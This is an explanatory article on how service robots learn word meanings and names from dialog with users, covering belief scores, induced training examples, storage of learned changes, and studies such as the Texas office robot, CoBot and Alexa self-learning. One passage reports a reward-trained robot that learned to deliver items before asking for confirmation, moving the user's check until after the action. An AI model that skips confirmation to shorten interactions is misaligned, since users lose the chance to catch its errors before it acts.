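# How service robots learn language from the people they serve, and how that learning can be checked

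## What it means for a robot to learn language from service requests

A service robot does jobs for people, such as carrying a parcel down a corridor, showing a visitor to an office or clearing a kitchen counter. Some take requests in ordinary language, spoken or typed, but people rarely phrase them the way the robot's designers expected. They use nicknames, misspell things and leave out much of what the robot needs to know. Since the 2010s, researchers have built robots that ask about what they did not understand and use the answers to understand later requests better.

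The early systems used separate programs for grammar, facts and conversation. According to *Foundation Models in Robotics* (Psiris, Argyriou and colleagues, 2026), roboticists began adding large neural networks trained on text and images from the web around 2018, and by 2022 and 2023 some had moved to vision-language-action models (VLAs), single networks that take camera images and an instruction and output robot motions. The older design is still the easiest to learn the subject from, because every step produces output a person can inspect.

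### One request, step by step

Suppose someone in an office types "Bring the planner to Dana" to a delivery robot. Two people called Dana work on that floor, and the robot's records list a calendar but nothing called a planner. The robot's response depends on its design. The design described below comes from *Learning to Interpret Natural Language Commands through Human-Robot Dialog*, by Thomason, Zhang and colleagues, whose robot drove around a computer science building in Texas in 2015.

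The sentence goes first to a semantic parser, a program that turns a sentence into a logical form. A logical form is a formal expression of what the sentence means. If the parser knew every word, this one would come out roughly as

`action(bring) ∧ patient(bring, the(λy.planner(y))) ∧ recipient(bring, dana)`

The sign ∧ means "and", the patient is the thing to bring, and `the(λy.planner(y))` means "the thing y such that y is a planner". The parser builds the expression using a word list that pairs each word with a grammatical category and a small piece of meaning. The category determines what the word can combine with. In "Mallory Morgan's office", for instance, the 's takes a person on its left and a kind of thing on its right, and returns the thing of that kind belonging to that person. Our robot's list has "bring" and "Dana" but no "planner", so the parser finds an action and a recipient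 and leaves a hole where the item should be.

Grounding links a word or a logical form to a particular person, place, object or property in the world. Until it is grounded, a logical form does not refer to anything in the building. The robot grounds "Dana" by querying its knowledge base, a stored list of people, places and items with facts about them. When asked about Mallory Morgan's office, the Texas robot could look for an office belonging to Mallory and find room 3508, but a query for Dana returns two people.

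The robot keeps both, with a score for each. These scores make up its belief state, meaning its current confidence in each possible answer to the question of what the user wants, with separate scores for the action, the item and the recipient. They all start at zero. When an utterance leaves k candidates open, the score of each candidate changes as follows:

new score = old score × (1 − α/k) + α/k

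Thomason and colleagues set α to 0.95, so each of the two Danas gets a score of 0.475. If there were only one Dana, the score would be 0.95. But the robot acts without asking only when a score exceeds α, so it asks a question even after a perfectly clear first request.

The robot asks about the part of the request with the lowest score. Here that is the item, so it asks "What should I bring?" This is a clarification question, an open question about a missing part of the request. The user types "The calendar." The robot then asks whom the delivery is for, and the user answers "Dana Reed." Her score rises to about 0.97, while the score of the other Dana, whom the answer left out, halves to about 0.24. Finally, the robot asks a confirmation question, which checks its guess and needs only a yes or a no: "You want me to bring the calendar to Dana Reed?" A yes sets the scores of everything in the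 question to 1.

That last rule relies heavily on a single "yes". *Augmenting Knowledge through Statistical, Goal-oriented Human-Robot Dialog* (Amiri, Bajracharya and colleagues, 2019) builds on the Texas system but gives a yes less weight. Its belief state holds probabilities, and its software assumes that the robot recognises a yes correctly only 80% of the time, so one yes makes a guess likelier without settling it. Each question also carries a small penalty (1 for a yes-or-no question, 1.5 for an open one), while a correct report of the request earns a large bonus and an incorrect one a much larger penalty. The software uses these values to work out whether to ask another question. It has to strike a balance because a robot that never asked would be quick but often wrong, and people would go back to fetching things themselves if it asked every time.

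Once the scores are high enough, the robot passes the finished goal to a planning program, which works out a sequence of steps. The Texas robot's planning program used facts from the sensors, such as whether a laser had found an office door open, to look for the most efficient plan. Other software steered the robot around tables and glass. The planning program uses only the goal, not the user's words, so if the goal names the wrong object, the robot will deliver that object.

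### What is left after the delivery

It is useful that the robot worked out which Dana the user meant, but it hasn't learned this. In the Texas design, every score goes back to zero when a new conversation starts, so "Dana" will be ambiguous again tomorrow.

Now suppose the user had added that Dana Reed has moved to room 3418, and the robot had written this into its knowledge base. This is a modest kind of learning, because the robot remembers a fact for later but no sentence changes its meaning. The robot parses "Dana Reed's office" exactly as before, and the phrase now refers to a different room. Thomason and colleagues designed their robot to work this way on purpose. An earlier system stored whole phrases such as "Mallory Morgan's office" as names for particular rooms, so after a move the phrase still referred to the old room until someone corrected it.

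The user said "planner", the robot did not understand, and the user then said "calendar". The robot can pair the original sentence with the meaning it settled on and retrain the parser on that pair. Such a pair is an induced training example, which is an utterance together with a meaning that the robot worked out from the rest of the conversation. The Texas system learned from one user's conversation that "planner" means the calendar. This changes how it interprets every later sentence containing "planner", whoever types it, including a colleague who wants the robot to bring a physical planner.

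The sense of learning that matters here includes the new room and the new meaning, but not the choice between two Danas. The new meaning has much wider effects than the new room.

A robot can store a fact about its surroundings as the meaning of a phrase. In the web version of the Texas experiment, participants saw pictures of the available items in numbered slots, and some asked for things like the "item in slot 5". The system learned to treat the whole phrase as a name for whatever item was in that slot. This worked because the items stayed in their slots. If someone had rearranged them, the system would have picked the wrong item, and a person checking the knowledge base would have found no error there.

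### Where a learned change is kept

Where a robot stores what it learns therefore matters. The five main places differ a good deal in who can inspect them and how hard it is to remove something from them.

| Place | What it might hold after the delivery to Dana | Who can read it | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | "planner" paired with the meaning *calendar*, and a weight | An engineer who knows the notation | Delete the entry and the example behind it, then retrain |
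| Knowledge base | Dana Reed's office is room 3418 | Almost anyone, after a short explanation | Correct or delete the fact |
| Classifier | Numbers that make the robot likelier to label a wall calendar "planner" | Nobody directly; people can only try it on objects | Remove the example and retrain |
| Text memory | A note: "Here, 'the planner' means the wall calendar" | Anyone with access to the notes | Edit or delete the note |
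| Model weights | Slight changes to a very large set of numbers | Nobody directly; people can only test behaviour | Restore an earlier copy, or retrain without the example |

The knowledge base is the most transparent of these. In Amiri and colleagues' system, it consists of short statements such as `item(coke)` and `recipient(alice)`, whose meaning anyone can see. But when the robot adds a new person, it also adds the name to the parser's word list, so removing that person properly means changing both the knowledge base and the word list.

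Word lists can partly correct themselves. Thomason and colleagues explain that if the parser picks up a wrong pairing, users will run into misunderstandings at first, but the pairing will lose weight as the parser meets the word in correct contexts. This correction is less dependable for a word that comes up twice a year than for a common one, because it relies on later users supplying those contexts. Deleting the entry by hand may not remove it permanently, since the next round of training can produce it again if the faulty training example stays in the collection.

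A classifier is a program that has learned from examples to sort things into kinds, such as camera images into planners and everything else. What it has learned is stored as a set of numbers, as it is in the weights of a neural network on a vastly larger scale. No single lesson has its own location among those numbers. Restoring an earlier copy to remove a bad lesson also removes every good one learned after it.

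A frozen model's weights do not change after release, so whatever a robot using one learns has to be stored outside the model. The software keeps a persistent memory of notes, examples, user profiles or pictures between conversations and gives it to the model later. In *HomeBody*, Huh, Gu and colleagues (2026) connected OpenAI's GPT Astra, a model that handles both images and text, to a humanoid robot with a library of ready-made skills such as walking to a place, picking something up and opening a drawer. Someone in a kitchen new to the system said they had forgotten their medicine and asked for it. The medicine was out of view, and the system located it from camera frames it had stored earlier. Nobody had trained the model on that kitchen. What the robot knew about the room was in its memory, and wiping the memory would have removed it.

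Notes in plain language are easy to read, but a reader can't be sure how one will affect the model's behavior. For example, the harmless-looking note about the planner can cause problems when somebody asks for a planner in another building.

### Why designers wanted robots to learn on the job

A robot that doesn't learn from conversation can search a request for keywords, which is easy but fails as soon as people vary their wording. Alternatively, its makers can collect a large set of sentences and pay people to label each with its action or logical form. Thomason and colleagues point out that this is expensive and covers only the variation in the collected sentences. Their own system started with 105 word-list entries and five labelled sentences, and learned the rest from conversation.

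Of those 105 entries, 40 named particular entities, and such vocabulary does not carry over to another building. Every workplace has its own people, rooms and objects, and several ways of referring to each. The Texas team's web participants had to send the robot to people identified in the instructions by full name, first name, nickname or title ("the Director"). A robot cannot learn who the Director is on a given floor from a general collection of English sentences, and anyone who compiled a list of such names by hand would have to revise it with every new hire.

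About half of this reasoning still holds now that robots can use models trained on much of the web. Nobody needs to teach a 2026 language model that a planner might be a calendar or a diary. But its training doesn't cover which Dana is which, where she sits this month, or that people in this office say "planner" when they mean the thing on the wall by the lift. Psiris and colleagues count a lack of semantic and physical grounding among the difficulties these models bring into robotics. Most of what the robot still has to learn is local, and the people making the requests know it.

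### Robots in homes in 2026

In private homes, people still make many of the robots' decisions. In August 2026, CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen* described a cleaning service from Tau Robotics, then in a pilot open to 1,000 San Francisco households. Technicians in virtual-reality goggles watch through the robot's cameras and step in when it gets stuck, and according to Tau's chief executive, Alexander Koch, it is mostly humans who direct where it vacuums. By early November, the company had done only a couple of hundred cleanings, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Tests Humanoid Robot Cleaning Service in San Francisco* (2026). Robots working by themselves are improving. *居家机器人，何时进家门？* ("When will home robots come into the home?") (苏, 2026) reports results that Figure AI published in September, in which its robots completed about 56% of whole tasks,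 such as making a bed or folding towels, in 30 homes not used in their training.

It is much less clear whether any of these machines learn language from the people they serve. Tau stores unblurred footage from customers' homes indefinitely to train future models unless the customer asks for deletion, according to MarketWatch's *Can a $55,000 robot load the dishwasher?* (2026). This trains the whole fleet on video, but it does not show that anything a customer says changes how a robot understands the next request. Other makers promise something closer to language learning. 1X's launch announcement, *NEO Home Robot* (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025), describes a memory that recalls past conversations and adapts the robot's responses over time. According to 苏, China Mobile has shown a robot dog that is meant to run household appliances when its owner tells it to do things "my usual way". The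 maker of the SeeLight S1, a household robot demonstrated in a model apartment in Wuhan, says the robot continues to learn through use, according to *China's first general-purpose humanoid robot undergoes real-home trials* (Shen and Du, 2026). None of these accounts explains what the robot stores, whether a lesson from one household reaches another, or how an owner would remove a wrong one. Some home robots probably now remember facts about their users, but it is not publicly known whether any of them lastingly changes how it interprets a word.

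The person who asks the robot for the planner also teaches it through their answers. That person may be mistaken, in a hurry, or playing a joke on the robot. The robot can pick up and carry objects, and it may later act on what it learned for somebody who was not part of the conversation. A mistake about a calendar would at worst waste a trip, but a mistake about medicine could injure someone. The safety questions are how far one person's answer should change what the robot does for everybody else, and who checks the change first.

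## Turning a misunderstood request into a training example

A robot can turn a request it failed to understand into an induced training example, because the user's later answers often reveal what the original sentence meant. The method assumes that the user wanted the same thing throughout the conversation. Several of the method's weaknesses arise because the robot cannot check this assumption.

### An idea from flight booking

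Artzi and Zettlemoyer (2011), in *Bootstrapping Semantic Parsers from Conversations*, developed the idea using old logs from automated travel-booking systems. In one log, a customer asks to fly from Atlanta to London on the evening of September 24 and return late in the morning of October 1. The system doesn't understand and asks "leaving what city?", then asks for the destination and then the date. It built these questions from templates, so a script could label each of its statements with a logical form. "Leaving atlanta", for example, is `from(fl, ATL)`, where fl is the flight under discussion. With each exchange, the log gains parts of the customer's first sentence in a form that a program can use.

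Nobody had labelled the customer's sentence itself, so the learning program generates many candidate meanings and gives each a loss, a number that is lower when the candidate fits better. One part of the loss compares the candidate with what the system went on to say. It gives more weight to the last statement in a run of corrections, because that statement probably settled the confusion, and it penalises details that never came up. The other part counts violations of eight simple rules about flights, such as the rule that one leg of a journey can't have two destinations. The parser then adds the word meanings in the best candidates.

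Artzi and Zettlemoyer tested this on logs from two booking systems, Lucent's and BBN's. They used an F1 score, which combines the share of the parser's answers that were exactly right with the share of all test sentences it got right (1 is perfect). Learning from conversations scored 0.56 on the Lucent logs and 0.79 on the BBN logs. The same parser trained on hand-labelled sentences scored 0.69 and 0.82, and a version that ignored the conversations scored 0 and 0.15. Learning from conversations therefore gave most of the benefit of hand labelling. The parser did better on the BBN logs despite having only 67 training sentences, against 208 for Lucent. BBN's system asked simple, closed questions, which encouraged people to make simpler requests that were easier to learn from.

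Artzi and Zettlemoyer also warned that a single conversation is weak evidence. The system's questions may miss part of what the customer wanted, or the customer may change plans halfway through. So they accumulated evidence over many conversations, which is harder for a robot that serves one floor of one building.

### How the Texas robot finds the missing meaning

Thomason and colleagues brought the idea to their office robot in 2015. The robot takes the meaning for its training examples from the goal it settles on, so its belief state matters for learning as well as for acting. Suppose someone types "go to the office" on a floor with ten offices. The parser knows every word and the robot can be confident that it should walk somewhere, but ten rooms fit the description. With α at 0.95 and k at 10, the score of each room rises from zero to

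0 × (1 − 0.95/10) + 0.95/10 = 0.095

The robot asks "Where should I walk?" and the user names one room. Now k is 1, and the score of that room becomes

0.095 × (1 − 0.95) + 0.95 ≈ 0.955

This is just over the 0.95 threshold. The other nine rooms drop by half, to about 0.048. The halving lets an early misunderstanding fade when the user rewords a request.

The robot chooses its next question partly at random. For each part of the request, it uses its best candidate with a probability equal to that candidate's score, and otherwise treats the part as unknown. With ten offices tied at 0.095, it usually asks where to go, but about one time in ten it names one of the offices and asks the user to confirm it. If it treats every part as unknown, it apologises and asks the user to reword the whole request.

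One user began with "please report to room 3418". The word list had no entry for "report", so the parser produced nothing and the robot asked the user to reword the request. The user typed "go to room 3418", which the robot understood. The robot then paired the original request with the logical form of the reworded one.

This pair doesn't show which word caused the trouble. A procedure called GENLEX finds it by trial and error. It combines words and phrases from the failed sentence with pieces of the known meaning and grammatical categories from existing entries, then tries to parse the sentence with each combination. The parser keeps the combinations that succeed. Here, the sentence parsed when "report" had the same meaning and grammar as "go", which can be followed by a phrase such as "to room 3418". From then on, the robot could understand "report to" followed by any room it knew.

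The slides from Thomason and colleagues' talk on the robot show the search on a smaller example. A user types "bring java to bob", the robot asks what it should bring, and the user answers "coffee". The final meaning has three parts: bringing, coffee and Bob. The program therefore tries "java" as another word for each of them. As a verb, it doesn't fit the grammar of the sentence. As a name for Bob it does fit, but then the user would be asking the robot to bring Bob to Bob. Only "coffee" gives the right meaning, so "java" enters the word list as a word for coffee. All the candidates come from meanings the robot already has, so this search can find a new word for coffee but could never discover that the kitchen also has tea. (Whether an unknown word is a new name or a misheard old one is a separate problem.)

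The robot can also learn from the answers to a question about one part of a request. It learned in this way that "planner" can mean the calendar. The participant who taught it that word had also typed "calender", and the robot learned that this misspelling meant the calendar too. A later participant wrote, "The robot fixed my grammatical error when I misspelled 'calender'".

The procedure doesn't distinguish a spelling mistake from a loose choice of word. These two lessons look identical in the word list, but the one from "calender" is much safer than the one from "planner". Someone in an office who types "calender" almost certainly wants a calendar, whereas "planner" was one person's attempt to name an object in a picture.

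### What the two experiments found

For the web experiment, Thomason and colleagues recruited 353 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. They excluded 17 who failed a simple question about who worked in a particular office. Each participant had to send the robot to a room and have an item delivered to a person. The instructions showed the items as pictures to avoid suggesting words for them. The researchers ran the participants in four batches and retrained the system after each of the first three. Roughly half of the people in each of those three batches supplied training conversations, while the rest tested the system on goals never used in training.

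Participants rated the statement "The robot understood me" from 0 (strongly disagree) to 4 (strongly agree). The average rating rose from 2.2 in the first test batch to 2.8 in the last, while agreement with "The robot frustrated me" fell from 2.2 to 1.5. In conversations that reached the correct delivery goal, the average number of messages users typed fell from 18 to 3.8. Requests to go to a room didn't get shorter (2.7 messages at first, 3.5 at the end), but they were already short and have only one detail to get right.

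The experiment with the physical robot was much smaller. Ten people tried the robot before it had learned anything. It then spent four days on the floor of the computer science building, where students could chat with it freely, and it learned from 35 goals that it understood and carried out. Ten new people then tried the retrained version. The share of users who completed their delivery rose from 20% to 60%, and the average rating for "The robot understood me" rose from 1.6 to 2.9. In both groups, 90% of users completed the walking task.

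The jump from 20% to 60% is weak evidence that the training helped, because only two out of ten people succeeded before it and six out of another ten after it. If the training had made no difference and eight of these twenty people would have succeeded with either version, chance alone would still produce a gap at least this wide about one time in six. Thomason and colleagues therefore report a trend, not a significant difference. The 60% figure is also imprecise, since six successes out of ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 30% to over 80%.

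The rise in how well people felt understood is statistically significant, so even these small groups provide some evidence that the training helped. But the second ten users were different people from the first ten, and there was no control group using a robot that had talked to people for four days without learning. The web experiment is better evidence, and the agreement between the two results adds some support. Neither experiment measured how many of the new entries in the word list were correct, so the robot could have become more pleasant to talk to while also learning a few wrong meanings.

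### Learning which questions to ask

In the 2015 design, the parser learned, but the rules for choosing questions stayed as the researchers had written them. Padmakumar, Thomason and Mooney (2017) built a system that learned both, described in *Integrated Learning of Dialog Strategies and Semantic Parsing*. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn more reward. The system received a large reward for carrying out the right task and a large penalty if it carried out a wrong one or the user quit. It also lost one point for every turn of conversation. Task success therefore served as a label for the questions, and the system learned something about what to ask even from failed conversations.

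Learning to parse language and learning which questions to ask can interfere with each other. Early on, the system may learn to avoid a question because its parser can't interpret the answers. Once the parser improves, the question becomes useful, but the system may still avoid it. Padmakumar and colleagues expected that updating both in small steps would help, so they compared four versions of the system on Mechanical Turk with a simulated robot. They collected training conversations in four batches of 50, followed by 100 test conversations.

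| What the system learned | Successful conversations | Average length when successful | "Robot understood" (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parser only | 75% | 12.4 | 2.93 |
| Questions only | 59% | 11.7 | 2.55 |
| Both, updated once at the end | 72% | 12.8 | 2.79 |
| Both, updated after every batch | 78% | 10.6 | 3.30 |

Padmakumar and colleagues describe all the differences in success as statistically significant. This can't be right for the gap between 78% and 75%, because establishing a difference that small would take more than a thousand conversations with each version. The shorter conversations and better ratings are a stronger argument for learning both together. The poor result for learning questions alone makes sense, since reinforcement learning usually needs many examples, whereas a parser can improve noticeably from a few.

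The parser itself had improved only a little. In the version that updated after every batch, its first guess at the meaning of a command was right 57.6% of the time, up from 56.4% before training. The correct meaning was among its ten best guesses 67% of the time, up from 61%, and the system considered all ten while it asked questions. So a robot can get better at its job without getting much better at understanding a command the first time it hears it.

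The system also learned to act on guesses it was less sure of. In one example, a user asks it to bring a hamburger to Peggy, the system asks what to bring, and the user repeats "the hamburger". The hand-written rules would then have asked the user to confirm the delivery. The trained system delivered the hamburger and then asked whether that was correct. This saves a turn, and a misdelivered hamburger does little harm. But the user now checks the robot's guess after the delivery instead of before it, and a reward for short conversations will encourage this whatever the robot is carrying.

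### What a user's "yes" can vouch for

Thomason and colleagues retrained their system only on conversations confirmed to have ended with the correct goal. In the web experiment, they had assigned the goals themselves, so they could check each outcome. With the office robot, only the user knew the intended goal, so after carrying out a goal, the robot asked whether it had done the right thing and retrained only if the user said yes.

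Keeping only conversations in which the user confirms the delivery is sensible, because it excludes those in which the user says the robot brought the wrong thing. But the confirmation doesn't show that the robot learned the right meaning for the user's words. Suppose someone asks for a stapler, which the robot doesn't have. The robot asks again what it should bring, the user asks for tape instead, and the robot brings it. When the robot asks whether this was correct, the user truthfully says yes. If the software treats the two requests as names for the same item, it now has a training example in which "stapler" means tape.

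Something similar has happened at large scale in a voice assistant. *Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI Agents* (Ponnusamy, Ghias and colleagues, 2019) describes how Amazon's Alexa learned to replace requests that often failed with rewordings that had worked for other customers. It learned to turn "play maj and dragons" into "play imagine dragons", which is what people wanted. But it also learned to turn a request for Lil Wayne's "Carter Five" into one for "Carter Four", probably because the first request often failed for a while, so people changed their minds and asked for something similar. Alexa counted any session that showed no sign of failure as a success, including these.

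Ponnusamy and colleagues report that the method cut failures by more than 30% on the requests it rewrote, though about one replacement made things worse for every twelve that made them better. Alexa could find many of the bad replacements by comparing failure rates with and without them, because it had data from millions of customers. An office robot with 35 successful conversations can't do that, because most of its new words will have come up only once or twice.

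A "yes" may also be less than honest. Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, asked 18 people to teach a simulated robot to bake a cake by sending it positive or negative feedback. On average, 69.8% of the feedback was positive. Most people gave more positive than negative feedback even in the first quarter of the training, well before the robot was doing the task properly. Some said they thought it would learn better from encouragement. Many also rewarded it for things they hoped it was about to do. This suggests that people who know they are teaching a robot will sometimes be kind to it at the expense of accuracy. However, rating a learner's progress isn't the same as answering a factual question about a delivery, so we can't use this figure to estimate how many false confirmations an office robot would get.

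Even an honest "yes" or "no" carries little information, because the robot learns from "no" that it was wrong but not which part was wrong. In *Learning to Learn Semantic Parsers from Natural Language Supervision*, Labutov, Yang and Mitchell (2019) tried to learn from fuller corrections, such as "no, what I really meant was before his job, not after". Their search system for emails and biographical facts used one parser to interpret the question and a second to interpret the correction, and trained the two to agree on what the question meant. The system must understand a correction before it can learn from it. The second parser could learn to ignore corrections and copy the first, so Labutov and colleagues say that both need some hand-labelled examples to start from. A robot that used this approach might at least notice that "forget the stapler, bring tape" is a change of plan.

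### When later conversations fail to correct a mistake

The other safeguard in the 2015 design is that later conversations should discredit a wrong meaning. This works only if later users use the word correctly and stay in the conversation until the robot understands the request.

Suppose the robot that has learned to call a calendar a planner also has a paper diary in its records. Someone who wants the diary asks for "the planner", and the robot offers to bring the calendar. If the person says no and explains until the robot brings the diary, the parser gets a training example that counts against the old meaning. If the person takes the calendar and says "yes" just to end the exchange, the parser gets another example that supports the wrong meaning. If the person walks away, the robot learns nothing, because it retrains only on successes. That filter keeps out bad examples, but it also excludes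 much of the evidence that could expose them.

People may also stop using a word that the robot doesn't understand. In the Lucent logs, Artzi and Zettlemoyer found that the booking system almost never understood when a customer specified an arrival time, so customers often worked out a suitable departure time and asked for that instead. They got their flights, but the logs contained nothing that could teach a parser about arrival times. The same could easily happen in an office, where people see the robot every day and soon learn which words to avoid. The robot's logs would then look the same as if nobody needed those words.

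A learned change can also alter the evidence used to test it. *Self-Aware Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI* (Ponnusamy, Mathialagan and colleagues, 2022) describes two ways this can happen in a system like Alexa. In one, the assistant often hears "play theme" when people want the song "Team", and it learns to substitute the correct title. "Play theme" now seems to work perfectly, so the next round of training drops the substitution as unnecessary. The errors come back, the system learns the substitution again, and the cycle repeats.

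In the other, worse case, the system starts replacing a request that used to work, such as "play la da dee", with a faulty substitute, and plays something else. If the training program treats the request and its substitute as equivalent, it counts the substitute's failures against the original request, which then appears to need replacing. According to Ponnusamy and colleagues, such a system will recover slowly, if at all. Their solution was to record which words came from the customer and which from the system, and to judge each substitution by its own results.

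This evidence comes from a voice assistant, and an office robot has far fewer users and a different kind of parser. But the same problem can arise in any system that makes substitutions silently and treats the absence of complaints as approval. The 2015 robot has some protection because it normally names the item and asks for confirmation before it sets off, so a user who asked for the planner will see the word "calendar" in time to object. A robot that has learned to skip the confirmation, as Padmakumar and colleagues' system sometimes did, loses some of that protection.

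More training data doesn't always help either. Thomason, Padmakumar and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Grounded Natural Language Understanding through Human-Robot Dialog*, built a successor to the Texas robot that could also move objects between rooms. It paired each user's first command with the action the user finally confirmed, then searched for a reading of the command that would lead to that action. The researchers trained it in three phases, with 150 online workers recruited for each. The third-phase parser overfitted, meaning that it matched its training sentences too closely to handle new ones well, so they used the second-phase parser for their tests. People rated the robot with that parser as more usable than the untrained version, though it didn't ask significantly fewer questions. Later conversations hadn't reliably corrected earlier mistakes, and the researchers found this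 out because they had kept the older parser and compared it with the newer one.

### The same signal in chatbots

Chatbot developers have since used the same idea without the logical forms. *Retrospective Learning from Interactions* (2024) describes a language model that reviews its past conversations, infers from people's replies whether it did well, and trains on the result without human labels. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) uses the user's next message more directly. If someone asks for a yes-or-no answer, gets a paragraph and complains, the model can usually do better once it has seen the complaint. The method compares how likely the model was to write each word of its original reply with how likely it would have been to write that word after seeing the user's next message. It then trains the model towards the second set of probabilities, so that it gives the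 better answer without the complaint.

Learning from user feedback also has known weaknesses. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) found that training on feedback from ordinary conversations improved a chatbot's results on MTBench, a common test of conversational ability, but not on a harder test. Some users prefer a detailed explanation and others a short answer. A complaint may also be about something the chatbot wrote several turns earlier, but the paper's method always assigned it to the most recent reply.

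## Deciding that a name is new and not misheard

Suppose someone asks a delivery robot to take a coffee to Nate. The robot asks whether the coffee is for Ellen, then whether it is for Alice, and the person says no both times. Either the robot keeps mishearing a name in its knowledge base, or Nate is missing from it. If the robot misheard, it should ask the person to repeat or type the name. If Nate is missing, more guesses won't help, because the robot can only suggest people in its knowledge base.

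A robot that assumes it misheard a new name keeps offering the wrong people until the user gives up. If it instead mistakes a misheard name for a new one, it creates a second entry for someone already in its records, and may then have to ask which of two identical entries for Ellen the user means. The Texas robot of 2015 didn't have to make this choice, because it could only learn new words for people and things already in its records.

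### Keeping every version of a name

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University had already found a way to avoid part of the problem. *Learning Environmental Knowledge from Task-Based Human-Robot Dialog* (Kollar, Perera and colleagues, 2013) describes how an office robot called CoBot learned what people call the rooms in a building. CoBot could drive to any room number on three floors but started with no names for the rooms. When a user said "Go to the bridge", it asked where the bridge was. The user answered "7300", CoBot asked whether it was going to room 7300, and after the user said yes, it stored "the bridge" as a name for that room.

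CoBot could learn a name without deciding whether it had heard it correctly, because it stored all the likely transcriptions its speech recogniser returned for each sentence. For one request, the top three were "go to Christina's office", "go to Kristina's office" and "goto christina office". Once the user had specified room 7008 and confirmed it, CoBot linked "Christina", "Kristina" and "christina office" to that room, so it could find the room whichever of these the recogniser produced next time. CoBot also counted how often each link had led to a confirmed trip, and links with higher counts had more influence on later guesses.

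This works well for a name that the recogniser garbles in the same few ways. But CoBot also split "Christina's office" into a person and a place, so it stored the word "office" as a name for room 7008. The word appeared separately in two of the three guesses, so it got a count of 2 from a single trip. In the experiment, "Christina" and "Office" became the two most common names for one of the six destinations. Kollar and colleagues treat this as a success, since the room is an office and Christina is likely to be in it. However, a visitor who asks for "the office" may well want a different one, and would have to notice the mistake when CoBot asked for confirmation.

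Nine people gave CoBot a total of 54 instructions in the experiment. Each had a map with six marked destinations and could use any wording. CoBot began with an empty knowledge base and kept what each person taught it for the next. Overall, it asked about half as many questions as a version that always asked for the action and the room. It learned the verbs quickly, because people used only three ("go to", "bring me" and "take me"). Place names took longer to learn, and CoBot only began to do better on them than the simpler versions after the seventh person. It asked fewer questions because it reused what earlier users had taught it, but it would reuse a wrong name just as easily.

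The Carnegie Mellon group extended the system in 2015 so that CoBot could also fetch objects and search the web for likely places to find them. In a test with ten people and 91 commands, CoBot asked 67% as many questions as a system that asked for every detail. By then its knowledge base listed "kick in" as a name for the kitchen, which was useful because the recogniser often misheard "kitchen" that way, but it also listed "bring me" as a person. The counts also made old facts slow to change. If Dana moved to another office, users would have to confirm the new room as many times as they had confirmed the old one before CoBot preferred it.

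CoBot could store names freely because every name mapped to a room number it already had. A person or an item missing from the records has no such number.

### One calculation for the request and another for what is missing

Amiri and colleagues designed their 2019 robot to add new people and items to its knowledge. It runs two partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs) side by side. A POMDP is a mathematical model for choosing actions when the true situation is hidden and the evidence about it is unreliable. Here the hidden situation is what the user wants, and the evidence is what the robot hears.

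The first POMDP covers every delivery the robot could make with the items and recipients it knows. The robot uses this POMDP to choose its questions, weighing the small penalties for asking against the large one for a wrong delivery. After each answer, it updates its belief state with Bayes' rule. It multiplies the probability of each possible request by how likely that answer would be if the request were the right one, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

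The second POMDP covers the same deliveries and adds some that involve an "unknown item" or an "unknown recipient". With four known items and four known recipients, there are 16 ordinary deliveries, plus four with an unknown recipient and four with an unknown item. This POMDP tracks how likely it is that a name is missing, using only the answers to confirmation questions, and never chooses a question itself. Amiri and colleagues kept the two POMDPs separate because a single model that also allowed for unknown names would have made conversations needlessly long. Neither POMDP includes a delivery in which both names are unknown, so the robot has to discover two missing names one at a time.

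A simplified calculation shows how slowly this evidence builds up. Suppose the robot knows four people. It starts with a 20% probability that the user means each of them and a 20% probability that the user means somebody it doesn't know. It also assumes that it hears "no" correctly 80% of the time. If the user says no to each of the four in turn, the probability that the person is unknown rises to 50%. A second "no" for each raises it to 80%. By then the user has rejected eight suggestions, and many people would have given up.

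### Measuring the robot's changes of mind

The robot therefore also looks for a pattern in its own uncertainty. Entropy is a measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is:

H = −Σ p × log₂ p

The sum runs over all the possibilities. If four people are equally likely, the entropy is 2, and if one of them is certain, it is 0. (Logarithms to another base would change these numbers but not the pattern.)

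When a user wants somebody the robot knows, the entropy of the robot's belief should mostly fall as the conversation goes on. If the robot doesn't know the person, entropy tends to fall when the robot settles on a wrong name and rise when the user rejects that name. Amiri and colleagues call this an entropy fluctuation. The robot compares the entropy of its last three belief states and counts a fluctuation if the middle value is the highest or the lowest.

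In this example, the robot knows four recipients and the user wants Nate. The numbers assume that the robot identifies a name or a "no" correctly 80% of the time, and that its mistakes fall evenly on the other names.

| What has just happened | Alice | Bob | Dana | Ellen | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the conversation | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 2.00 |
| User says "Nate", robot hears "Ellen" | 7% | 7% | 7% | 80% | 1.04 |
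| User says no to Ellen | 17% | 17% | 17% | 50% | 1.79 |
| User says "Nate", robot hears "Alice" | 71% | 6% | 6% | 18% | 1.28 |

In the first three rows, the middle entropy (1.04) is the lowest, so the robot counts one fluctuation. In the last three, the middle entropy (1.79) is the highest, so it counts a second. If the user had wanted Ellen and said yes, entropy would have fallen from 2.00 to 1.04 to 0.42 with no fluctuation. Ellen is still the most likely recipient after the first "no" because the software allows for the possibility that it misheard the answer.

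The robot mistakes "Nate" for a name it knows partly by design. When the parser can't interpret part of a request, the software fills in a known value at random so the conversation can continue. A name the robot doesn't know therefore tends to lead to a series of wrong guesses, which the user rejects.

### How much evidence the robot needs

The robot adds an entry if either of two things happens: the probability of a missing item or recipient rises above a threshold τ, or the number of fluctuations rises above a threshold Δ. Both depend on the size of the knowledge base, which Amiri and colleagues define as the number of possible requests plus one for the end of the conversation. If r is the square root of that size, rounded down, then

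τ = 1/(1 + e^(−r)) − 1/r

Δ = r

For the three sizes they tested, this gives:

| Size | Items × recipients | r | τ | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 4 × 4 | 4 | 0.982 − 0.250 = 0.73 | 4 |
| 26 | 5 × 5 | 5 | 0.993 − 0.200 = 0.79 | 5 |
| 37 | 6 × 6 | 6 | 0.998 − 0.167 = 0.83 | 6 |

A longer list thus demands more evidence. This is reasonable, because the robot has more ways to mistake one known name for another.

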